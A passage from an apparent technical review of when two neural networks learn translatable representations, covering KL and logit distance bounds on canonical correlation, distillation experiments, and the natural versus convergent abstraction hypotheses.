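This happens because KL divergence weights each difference by the probability of the output. Suppose two classifiers are both almost certain that a picture shows a cat. The first gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "spaceship" one in a billion, while the second does the reverse. The KL divergence is about 0.000007 in natural logarithms, so the disagreement hardly affects the loss. Yet the geometry of the last layer depends on these small probabilities, so the cat is much closer to the dogs in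 the first classifier and closer to the spaceships in the second.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one network, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is a weaker result than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close. The researchers had also limited the last layer to two dimensions, which forces ten classes into a ring-like arrangement. Real classifiers have many more dimensions, so each class has room for more neighbours.

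To get a guarantee, we need a distance that also counts unlikely outputs. Nielsen and colleagues first proposed the *log-likelihood variance distance*, which rescales the log-probabilities of each output and measures how much the difference between the models varies from input to input. It also makes the same comparison across outputs. If the distance is ε and the last layer has M dimensions, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.0007 for 768 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart to meet this condition. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had both smaller distances and more similar representations, even where the bound was uninformative.

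A simpler repair followed in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. The *logits* are the scores f(x)·g(y) for all the outputs, shifted so that they add up to zero. If u(x) and u′(x) are the logits of two models, the squared logit distance is the average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² over inputs. In the example of the cat, the logit distance is 9.8, even though the KL divergence is almost zero. The researchers prove that

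mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ),

where d is the logit distance, m the number of dimensions and μ the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of their m main directions. If the model barely uses one of its dimensions, μ is small and the predictions have to be extremely close before the bound says much.

A small KL divergence limits the logit distance if no output has a probability below some value τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Real language models give many tokens far lower probabilities than that, which makes the multiplier even larger and the guarantee useless in practice.

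The researchers also tested how the choice of distance affects *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, students trained to minimise KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with their teachers, while those trained on logits reached 0.76 to 0.77. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 48 and 49 percent. On pictures of birds, the KL students classified species well, but a linear probe identified attributes such as crest colour only slightly more often than the 3 percent expected from guessing. For one kind of logit-trained student, the probe's accuracy was within 17 percentage points of that of a probe on the teacher.

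However, these experiments don't isolate the effect of the distance. On the birds and on an artificial dataset, the logit-trained students also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained to minimise it. Training on logits may have been easier to optimise. A fairer comparison would stop training both kinds of student at the same KL divergence and then compare their representations.

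### Natural or convergent abstractions

These theorems give conditions under which a translation must exist, but they don't explain why trained networks would come to use concepts that can be translated. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the world supports compact summaries that are useful for many purposes, and many kinds of mind converge on them. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal arguments, based on what training favours, for expecting this convergence wherever natural latents exist. First, a system that can pass on only limited information has to keep whatever connects its observations, and a natural latent is the smallest summary that does this. Second, a system that has to cope with losing any one input will tend to track what several inputs have in common.

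According to the *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, proposed in 2026, learners' concepts often agree because the learners themselves are similar. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both have to swim fast. Squid hunt in the same water but have very different bodies, because they never had a backbone. Similarly, two networks may share a concept because they have similar data, objectives and architectures, and may stop sharing it when one of these changes.

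Image classifiers usually agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a change too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, the changes needed to fool them began to make sense to people. For instance, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The network's more human concept of "mountain" therefore depended on how the researchers had set it up. This doesn't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the better design may have helped the network find the natural concept.

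Most of the agreement described in earlier sections isn't evidence for one hypothesis over the other, because the networks had similar designs and learned from similar human-made data. One finding suggests that shared structure in the world isn't enough for convergence. Language models can learn separate internal representations of the same concept when it appears in two forms, such as the same facts in English and in Swahili.

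Researchers could test this more directly with artificial data, by generating observations from a known natural latent and training networks with different architectures and objectives on them. The theorem implies that the latent can be recovered from any network whose internal state mediates between the observations, so the test would be whether a simple probe can find it. Success with a linear probe in nearly every network would favour the natural abstraction hypothesis, but if the probe worked only for certain architectures or objectives, the convergent abstraction hypothesis would be the better explanation.
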